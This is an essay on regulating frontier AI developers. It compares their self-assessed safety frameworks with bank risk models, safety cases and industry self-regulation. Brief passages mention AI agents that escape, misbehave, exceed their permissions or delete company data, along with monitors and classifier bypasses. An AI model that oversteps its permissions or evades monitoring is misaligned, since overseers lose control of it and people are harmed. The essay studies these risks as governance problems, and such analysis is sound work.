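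Bigley and Roberts found that the department also supported improvisation within limits. Crews could use tools in unusual ways or depart from a routine, as long as they kept to the overall aims. This depended on everyone having an up-to-date understanding of the incident. Officers formed their own understanding of the fire, passed it up and down the chain of command, and briefed whoever took over from them. Because roles and reporting lines were already settled, people could concentrate on the fire.

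The study explains how a formal structure can be flexible, but it doesn't establish that the structure saves lives, because it covered a single department and didn't compare its results with those of departments organised differently. The system has also worked unevenly elsewhere. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters and found that it worked best when its users already formed a community and faced routine demands. People who first meet at a disaster may share a chart of roles but little else, much as the English intensive care units shared Michigan's procedures but rarely spoke to one another.

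### Do AI practices meet these conditions?

Several AI practices meet some of the conditions that helped standard procedures work in hospitals, but none meets them as well as preventing central-line infections does.

| Practice | Is there a known remedy? | Can the company see the result? | How quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to model weights | Largely, from ordinary computer security | In access records and staged attacks, but a real theft may go unnoticed | Days or weeks |
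| Blocking misuse with classifiers | Partly, since attackers adapt | In staged attacks, but much less in real use | Hours or days |
| Testing for biological misuse | No agreed method | Only through substitutes, such as exams and laboratory trials | Weeks to many months |
| Responding to a misbehaving AI agent | Partly, for example by stopping the run | Often, if monitoring works | Minutes to days |

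Protecting model weights most closely resembles the infection problem, and some of the remedies are similar. Michigan's doctors asked every day whether each patient still needed a central line. A developer could likewise check every week whether each employee and program still needs access to the weights. It could also give any engineer the authority to stop an unapproved copy, as staff in Michigan could stop a colleague who skipped a step.

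A company can't judge its security by counting thefts, because it may have suffered none or failed to notice one, much as an intensive care unit that rarely takes blood cultures can miss infections. A better measure is how often outside testers can reach a decoy file and how long the company takes to detect them. Staff would get results within weeks and could see whether a new precaution had helped. They might also be more willing to accept controls that slow their work if they had watched someone get past the old ones. But testers may be less capable than a foreign spy agency, so a good score would not guarantee safety against one.

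Developers get feedback on classifiers even faster, because they can run thousands of attempted attacks against a new version before releasing it and record how many succeed. An action rule that prescribes a particular classifier would probably become outdated as attackers change their methods. A goal rule, such as a maximum success rate for a regularly updated set of attacks, would let staff keep improving the defence.

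Responding to an escaped or misbehaving agent is more like fighting a wildfire. Nobody can write the full response in advance, but a company can decide beforehand who takes charge, who may shut systems down and who briefs other organisations. The Hugging Face break-in started in one company's test and damaged another company's systems, so common roles and terms could be useful across companies as well as within them. Research on disasters suggests that these roles and terms would work much better if the companies' staff had practised together.

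Testing for biological misuse meets the fewest conditions. The outcome that matters is an attack, which developers hope never to observe, and laboratory trials have been slow and hard to interpret, as Anthropic found. Surgical teams can complete a checklist perfectly without anyone knowing whether it protects patients, and something similar might happen if every developer had to use the same test and pass mark.

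Some steps in biological testing suit a standard procedure much better. One is letting the model reason step by step, which Anthropic left out of some tests in its first year. Testers can check the test record to see whether each such step was done, and can often see within hours whether it raised the model's score. A common procedure could also require developers to report how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, so outsiders could tell a model that can't help with a weapon from one that nobody tested properly.

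## What happens when companies design and measure their own safety?

In Michigan, infection-control staff from outside each intensive care unit counted its infections. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly set their own thresholds, run their own tests and choose who checks the results. Large banks have worked under a similar arrangement for almost two decades. Because some borrowers default every year, researchers can compare the risks that banks reported with the defaults that followed.

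### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it can survive more bad loans. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital because a bank's failure harms many people besides its shareholders.

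The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issued the first international rules on bank capital in 1988. They sorted loans and other assets into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight. Since all the loans in a category needed the same capital, a bank could earn more interest by choosing the riskier ones. The second set of rules, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, tried to correct this. Banks could keep to the standard weights or, if their supervisor approved, estimate the risk of each loan with their own models.

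Suppose a bank lends €100 million and has to hold capital equal to 8% of the loan's risk-weighted value.

| How the bank sets the risk weight | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight | 50% | €4 million |
| Its own model | 20% | €1.6 million |
| Its own model, with a floor at 72.5% of the standard result | 36.25% in effect | €2.9 million |

With €4 million of capital, the bank could make €100 million of these loans at the standard weight, or €250 million at the weight from its own model. The lower weight may be correct, because some borrowers are very safe, but the bank gains from a low estimate either way. The Basel Committee agreed on this floor in 2017 to replace an older one that countries had applied inconsistently.

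### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45 large ones chose to use their own models to determine their capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, and only after the bank had used each model internally for at least three years. For several years, therefore, each bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others, and the bank reported estimates for both.

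The researchers could then compare estimates for a company that had borrowed from two of these banks. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the requirement. At a typical level of risk, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

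The wider figures for the 45 banks, from 2008 to 2012, show that the lower estimates were also less accurate.

| | Bank's estimate set the capital | Standard weight set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% and 3.0% | 1.9% and 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

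The loans that banks reported as safer defaulted more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Banks underestimated default rates most where doing so saved them the most capital. Among the loans they rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required against the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

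There are more innocent explanations. If several honest banks assess a company, the one with the most optimistic model will probably offer the best terms and win the loan. The risk estimates on a bank's books would then be too low on average, even though nobody had deliberately lowered them. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk. When a portfolio switched, banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers, where supervisors might have noticed the change. The errors were concentrated in new loans. The researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud, and suggest that staff may have had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower.

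The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them, and a supervisor who checks only the ranking will miss this.

### Fifteen banks and the same loans

American regulators have a more direct way to compare banks, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used reports from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013 to compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Some banks consistently reported higher or lower risk than the median, and those with less capital tended to report lower risk. The estimated chance of default could differ by as much as one percentage point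 between a bank with little capital and one with plenty, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third.

Plosser and Santos found that the link between capital and estimates remained when they looked at changes within each bank, which suggests that it isn't simply a result of optimists running the banks with little capital. The link was also stronger for privately owned borrowers, which outsiders know less about. But comparing estimates with the median can only show which bank disagrees with the others, not which bank is right.

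Other research suggests that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with incentives. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks found large differences in their estimates of default, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes disagreement partly to incentives and partly to different models and private information, and finds that borrowers pay more interest on loans that banks disagree about. A regulator that required every bank to use the same model would remove the self-serving differences, but also some that reflect real information.

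### Why regulators kept the models and set a new floor

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) still holds that a bank's own model should measure risk more accurately than a standard weight. The Committee also concedes that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk weights, and that risk-weighted assets varied between banks far more than differences in the riskiness of their loans could explain. It therefore kept the models for most loans but limited how much a bank can gain from them, requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

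The floor applies to the total, so a bank can still use a very low weight for one loan if its other loans keep the total high enough. The floor works even if the supervisor can't tell which of a bank's hundreds of estimates are wrong. But it also brings back some of the problem the models were meant to solve. If the loan in the example were the bank's only asset, the bank would need €2.9 million of capital whether its model produced a weight of 20% or 36%, so capital requirements would give it no reason to choose the safer borrower.

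After a decade of experience, the Committee went further for some assets. It stopped banks from using their own models for shares, and from using the most flexible kind of model for loans to other banks and large companies. These borrowers default too rarely for a bank to have enough data to build a reliable model. The Bank of England's *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards near-final part 2* (2024) includes similar restrictions for what it calls low-default portfolios.

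Behn and colleagues doubt that handing the modelling to regulators would have worked either, since banks would look for borrowers whose risk the official model underestimated. They also found that the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, which couldn't afford the models, so the flexible rules had given the largest banks a further advantage.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

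When failures are too rare to yield useful statistics, a regulator can ask for an argument that a system is safe. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted such arguments, called safety cases, after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. The resulting leak exploded, and 167 people died.

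Until then, the government had mostly told operators what equipment and procedures to use, and sent inspectors to check. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, warned in 1990 that complying with such rules could take precedence over thinking about safety more widely. He recommended that the operator of each platform write a safety case that identified what could cause a major accident and explained how the operator controlled those hazards. Regulations in 1992 made this compulsory, and an operator needed the regulator to accept its safety case to run the platform. Cullen also wanted a different regulator, because the department then in charge of offshore safety was also responsible for oil production.

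In a safety case, the people who know the platform best do the analysis, but they also want to keep it running. This went wrong with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

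Haddon-Cave's review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief, and its writers missed the dangers that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry had also hired an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which supported the work without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that their writers would look for dangers and other people would read them.

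There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1992, but such disasters were rare before. If they happened once every 25 years on average, there would be about a one in four chance of going 34 years without one, even if safety cases did nothing. The industry also got a new regulator and new emergency valves on its pipelines at around the same time as safety cases. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the subject in 2011 and found plenty of opinions and advice on writing safety cases but few careful evaluations. She worried that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports their conclusion.

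Cullen's argument for safety cases is still good, because a list of required equipment would probably not have revealed how maintenance and operations on Piper Alpha could combine to cause a disaster. But the evidence for safety cases consists of this kind of reasoning and individual accidents, with nothing comparable to the infection counts from Michigan.

### Rules that require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines a wider group of rules that includes safety cases. Under these rules, the regulator requires a company to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, rather than telling it which technology to use or what result to achieve. They apply the process rules of workplace safety to a whole company.

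American meat plants must identify what could contaminate food at each stage, choose the points at which they can control it, set a limit for each point and record whether they stay within it. The government doesn't set these limits or approve each plant's plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and act against a plant that ships contaminated meat. Massachusetts has a much weaker rule for toxic chemicals. Companies must study how they use the chemicals and plan how to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the companies don't have to carry it out or show it to the public.

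Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules are most useful where the regulator can't easily measure the harm, and where companies either differ too much for one technology to suit them all or have technology that keeps changing. If the regulator could measure the harm, it could set a limit instead. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, which is a good reason for California's SB 53 to require frameworks without dictating their contents. SB 53 is also stricter than the Massachusetts law because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

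A regulator who can't measure a harm can't easily tell a good plan for preventing it from a bad one. Meat inspectors can test the meat, but a regulator reading a biological threshold in a safety framework has nothing as simple to test.

Planning rules have had some effect on pollution. Fourteen American states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this to compare just over 31,000 American factories. Factories under the rules cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

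However, factories report their own releases, so the results depend partly on how carefully they measure. A programme may make a factory's pollution look worse by getting it to measure more carefully, or look better if nobody checks the programme.

The evidence on companies' environmental management systems, which involve much the same planning, is mostly favourable but uneven. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe research in which British facilities with these systems kept better records and trained more staff than similar facilities without them, but had just as many accidents and enforcement actions. They also cite Louisiana Pacific, a wood products company that adopted its system after the government sued it over air pollution, so the lawsuit may explain any later improvement. In an earlier paper, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector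 Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that planning rules can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection.

A modest reduction in pollution is worthwhile because each tonne avoided does some good, but a modest effect would be much less reassuring from a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### What AI companies choose for themselves

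An AI company has more freedom than the German banks did. A bank supplied an estimate, and the regulator's formula turned it into a capital requirement. Under its own framework, an AI company decides what to estimate, how to test for it, which results are too dangerous and how to respond to them. German banks that could estimate more of the formula's inputs had lower risk weights and higher losses than banks that could estimate only the chance of default. There was too little data to be sure that the extra freedom was the cause.

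A threshold also changes when a company benefits from understating a result. A bank gains a little from every small reduction in its risk estimate. A company whose limit is 1.5 times a novice's normal chance of success gains nothing by reporting 1.1 instead of 1.2, but may avoid months of delay by reporting 1.4 instead of 1.6. Outsiders should therefore look hardest at results just below a limit.

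A company can clear a borderline model without lying if it chooses which of its own safety trials to count. Suppose each trial has a 30% chance of clearing a model that is over the limit. If the company can run three independent trials and find reasons to distrust any that the model fails, the chance that at least one clears the model is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The company could prevent this by stating in advance which trial will count and publishing the results of any others.

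AI developers can also face a version of the banks' problem with optimistic models. Suppose several honest companies have equally dangerous models, and each somewhat misjudges how dangerous its own is. The company that most underestimates the danger will probably release first. Released models will then tend to be riskier than their developers believe, even if the developers' errors average out to zero. This is a reason to want a second opinion even when a company is honest.

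The American loan data suggest a way to compare developers' safety assessments. Several developers could apply their own tests and thresholds to the same model, such as one whose weights anyone can download, and a government institute could compare the results. Each company could keep using its own methods. If four companies put the model in a class that needs strong safeguards and the fifth does not, the institute should ask the fifth to explain its result before asking it to change anything, because its test might be the best one.

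Regulators could also look for evidence of what a company believes when it isn't talking to them, like the banks' interest rates. A developer might tell drug companies that its model can do the work of an experienced biologist, but report that the model gives novices little help. Both statements may be true, but an assessor should ask how they fit together.

A floor for AI might use a common test to assign each model to one of four levels of safeguards. A company with better evidence could argue for one level lower at most. As with the banks, the common test could be cruder than the company's own and still rule out the most implausible results. But the floor would depend on the quality of that test, and companies might train models to do badly on it. A floor would be easier to build for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model try to break into a practice network, than for biological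 weapons, where developers haven't agreed on a test.

### Defaults are common and AI catastrophes are not

The German study was possible because 2% to 3% of the loans defaulted each year. If a bank estimates a 1% chance of default for each of 5,000 independent loans, it should expect about 50 defaults. If 100 borrowers default, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. Catastrophes are much harder to check this way. If an AI company estimates its chance of causing one at 0.1% a year and is right, it has a 99% chance of going ten years without one. If the real figure is 1% a year, that chance is still 90%, so ten safe years would give outsiders almost no evidence about which figure was correct.

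Bank regulators faced a milder version of this problem with borrowers who rarely default, and responded by restricting banks' use of their own models. By the same reasoning, a regulator would assess the most catastrophic AI risks instead of leaving this to the companies. But a bank regulator can replace a bank's model with a standard risk weight based on long experience of lending. An AI regulator has no such experience, so its standard could be as wrong as the company's estimate, though the regulator would at least have no commercial interest in releasing the product.

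Bank capital and AI safeguards also fail differently. Capital covers losses whatever their cause, so a bank that misjudges one borrower can still repay its depositors. If a classifier misses a request for help with a pathogen, the request goes through unless another safeguard catches it. Optimistic measurement is therefore more dangerous in AI than in banking, and it is also harder to detect.

The bank comparison works better for small failures, which AI companies see often. Before releasing a model, a company could record its forecasts of how many attempts to get past its classifier will succeed, how often its agents will exceed their permissions, and how quickly its monitors will detect these failures. An assessor could compare the forecasts with the results after three months. A company that repeatedly expects one failure in 1,000 and gets one in 100 probably deserves less trust when it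 estimates the risk of failures too rare to count. But a company could forecast everyday failures accurately and still be wrong about catastrophes.

### Internal audit and outside review

Banks and most large listed companies have an internal audit department that checks whether the company controls its risks. It reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that frontier developers had anyone checking their compliance with their own frameworks, although outside groups tested particular models and other firms certified ordinary computer security. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage severe risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. Under the White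 House accord, six companies must also form an internal team and hire an outside auditor.

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could work.

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect what the model can really do, and whether classifiers hold up under attack | Quickly | High |
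| System | Access to weights, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, who can stop it and what the board hears | Slowest | Low |

A company rushing to satisfy the accord may want to start with governance audits, which are cheap and don't delay releases. These audits can find problems such as a safety committee that never meets. But the German banks would probably have passed one, because they had approved models, documented procedures and annual reviews, and their estimates were still too low. Anthropic's plan has the same weakness, since outsiders would check whether the company has followed its procedures but not whether the results were good. At least some audits have to check whether the company's measurements are right.

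Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. They suggest combining a regular schedule with quick reviews when something important changes. Auditing this often would require scarce specialists and could slow releases enough that managers resist it.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. The insiders could see the most sensitive material, such as how the company protects its model weights, while the outsiders would add expertise and some independence. The company could let outsiders work in a secure room or give them access for a limited time. This seems sensible, but the company would still choose which outsiders to hire and what they see. In their Carnegie report on SB 53, Singer and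 colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors, which would also make it easier to replace one who had grown too close to a company.

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. After each major release, a board could ask its auditors to choose one important test, without warning the team that ran it, and repeat it from the raw model. The board could then publish both results and any disagreement that the auditors and the team couldn't resolve. Auditors would find this hard to do without having read the reports.

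## Would a common standard hold without outside enforcement?

Even an honest company may leave out a safeguard if it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with competitors. Suppose two frontier developers are each considering a safeguard that costs 3 units of money to adopt. Each company that adopts it makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 units to each of them, because a disaster at either company would bring lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws for both.

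| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If both adopt the safeguard, each gains 4, loses 3 and ends up with 1. But each is better off by 1 without it, whatever the other does. So neither adopts it, although each would prefer that both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies that want to slow down.

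If a safeguard costs a company 3 and is worth 4 to it, the company will adopt it whatever its competitors do. Ordinary protection against theft may be like this, since a developer's model weights are its main product.

A safeguard may also provide no benefit until every company has it, for example if attackers move to the least protected model. A company that adopts it alone then loses 3, but each company still gets 1 if both adopt it. A company that dropped out would get 0 instead of 1, so neither gains by doing so. Each only needs to be confident that the other has really adopted the safeguard. Inspections might be enough in this case, but the prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty.

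In the prisoner's dilemma, any fine above 1 for not adopting the standard would change both companies' decisions if inspectors always caught the offender. If they caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed 10.

Two companies that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until it discovers that the other has dropped it, then drops its own permanently. A company that drops the safeguard first gets 2 a round until the other finds out and nothing afterwards. If both keep the safeguard, each gets 1 a round for as long as the rounds continue. If discovery takes one round, keeping the safeguard is at least as good as dropping it when the chance of each further round is at least 50%. If discovery takes three rounds, the chance has to be at least 79% (because 0.79³ is about a half). This kind of cooperation is difficult for frontier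 developers because many of their safeguards are hard to see from outside and some developers think a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### How the frameworks treat competitors

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It separates the measures that the company plans to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry.

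The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry widens as models become more dangerous. For models that could help novices make known weapons, Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends protection against most state-backed thieves and even the most privileged insiders. Its own plans for these models include experimental security projects, central records of all critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports that outsiders review. It says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced by acting alone.

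Anthropic defended the change by saying that its tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to provide. It pointed out that RAND had described the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible" and had said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

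This is a reasonable argument for not promising the impossible, but a weaker one for dropping the promise to pause, because a company can always pause, however difficult the safeguards are. Anthropic justifies dropping that promise by claiming that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". GovAI's analysis found that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards, so the immediate loss was small, but competitors lost a public example of a company that had promised to stop.

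Anthropic replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
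| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

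The second commitment could solve the prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to adopt the safeguard whenever B does, B can no longer get 2 by leaving A to adopt it alone. B now gets 1 if it adopts and 0 if it doesn't, so it adopts. But if B makes the same promise to A, each can wait for the other forever without breaking its promise. The condition also covers all competitors, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the commitment.

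Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. Under the current wording, the commitment doesn't take effect when evidence is missing. Anthropic could reverse this by promising to meet the higher standard unless it had strong evidence that a competitor did not. It would then have a reason to find out what competitors were doing, and those competitors would have less to gain from secrecy.

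The first commitment may already be partly relevant, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. But its chief executive says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company is unlikely to have clear evidence that nobody will soon catch up. Its framework therefore probably didn't require it to delay anything. Anthropic clarified in April that the framework leaves it free to pause in other circumstances.

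OpenAI's 2025 framework, still in force in August 2026, allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar allowance for security.

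OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards when a competitor behaves badly, while Anthropic's second commitment requires it to raise its own only when all its competitors behave well. Under either clause, one careless company at the frontier is enough to permit weaker safeguards than would otherwise be required.

### Leading by example

Amodei argues that a company can still improve the industry by acting first, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence.

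In the two-company example, A would adopt the safeguard alone if it gained more than 1 in recruits, customers or reputation by doing so. That might happen with practices outsiders can see, such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. A company is less likely to gain enough from a control deep inside the training system, because few applicants will hear about it.

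Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the safety standard at "the top" is still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, a company that speeds up both this race and the race to improve safety may do more harm than good. Amodei admits that Anthropic influences others most when it leads, and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz also suspects that some applicants praise a practice mainly to get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what good researchers want.

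Whether this strategy works depends on how much of the competition Anthropic causes and how much would exist anyway. Other developers adopted capability thresholds after Anthropic did, but nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic acted alone in postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). He says no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

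The delay may have given the rest of the world very little extra time. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic didn't stop its other research during the delay, so much of the work towards later models could continue.

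Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate does not independently support Lifland's, since they used the AI Futures Project's model.

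The delay is worth more than these figures suggest, because Anthropic mainly wanted better security before the new model existed. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as before. But the figures show how little extra time one company can give everyone else. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and that only an international agreement could provide them.

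In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

Companies could also agree to pause together. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities should pause some of its work, and that other developers should then pause similar work until they had met agreed safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. But an agreement between competitors to hold back a product may break American antitrust law. According to an article in Lawfare, a company that pauses alone raises little concern because there is no agreement,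 and the legal risk varies with how much commitment a scheme requires. A binding agreement would solve the prisoner's dilemma best, but companies might need a law to make one without antitrust risk.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

The chemical industry tried to raise its own standards after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged trust in chemical companies generally. In 1988, the American industry's trade association began requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members adopted codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and preparing for emergencies. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

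Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used official records of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others.

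Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). After trying to correct for the possibility that companies with particular pollution problems were more likely to join, they found that pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 15.9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants outside the programme. That is a large difference, because pollution from all the plants in the study was falling by only about 4% a year.

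However, in a separate study, the same researchers estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%. The size of both effects depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

The contrast may be because an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and makes the news, whereas most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to the neighbours. Preventing accidents may have been worth the cost to each company, with the shared codes mainly helping managers do it well. Cutting pollution was closer to the prisoner's dilemma. If so, a voluntary AI standard should work best against failures that hurt the developer itself, such as an agent that deletes the company's own data,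 and worst against risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

In 2005, the association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Both pollution studies cover earlier years, so they can't show whether certification helped. Certification removed one weakness of the original programme, but auditors certified how a company managed its risks rather than how much it polluted. British facilities with similar management systems had as many accidents as others.

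### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging example of self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, and all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

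INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches people at work, discusses problems with managers and rates the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare.

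A poor rating also costs money. Plant owners buy property insurance from a mutual company they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. American law also requires the owners of all the reactors to contribute if an accident does more damage than a plant's own liability insurance covers, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

Peer pressure was still not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In March 1987, the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, blaming senior management, and the company's chief executive and president soon left. Rees treats the case as a turning point because INPO could put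 more pressure on companies once they had seen that the regulator was willing to close a plant.

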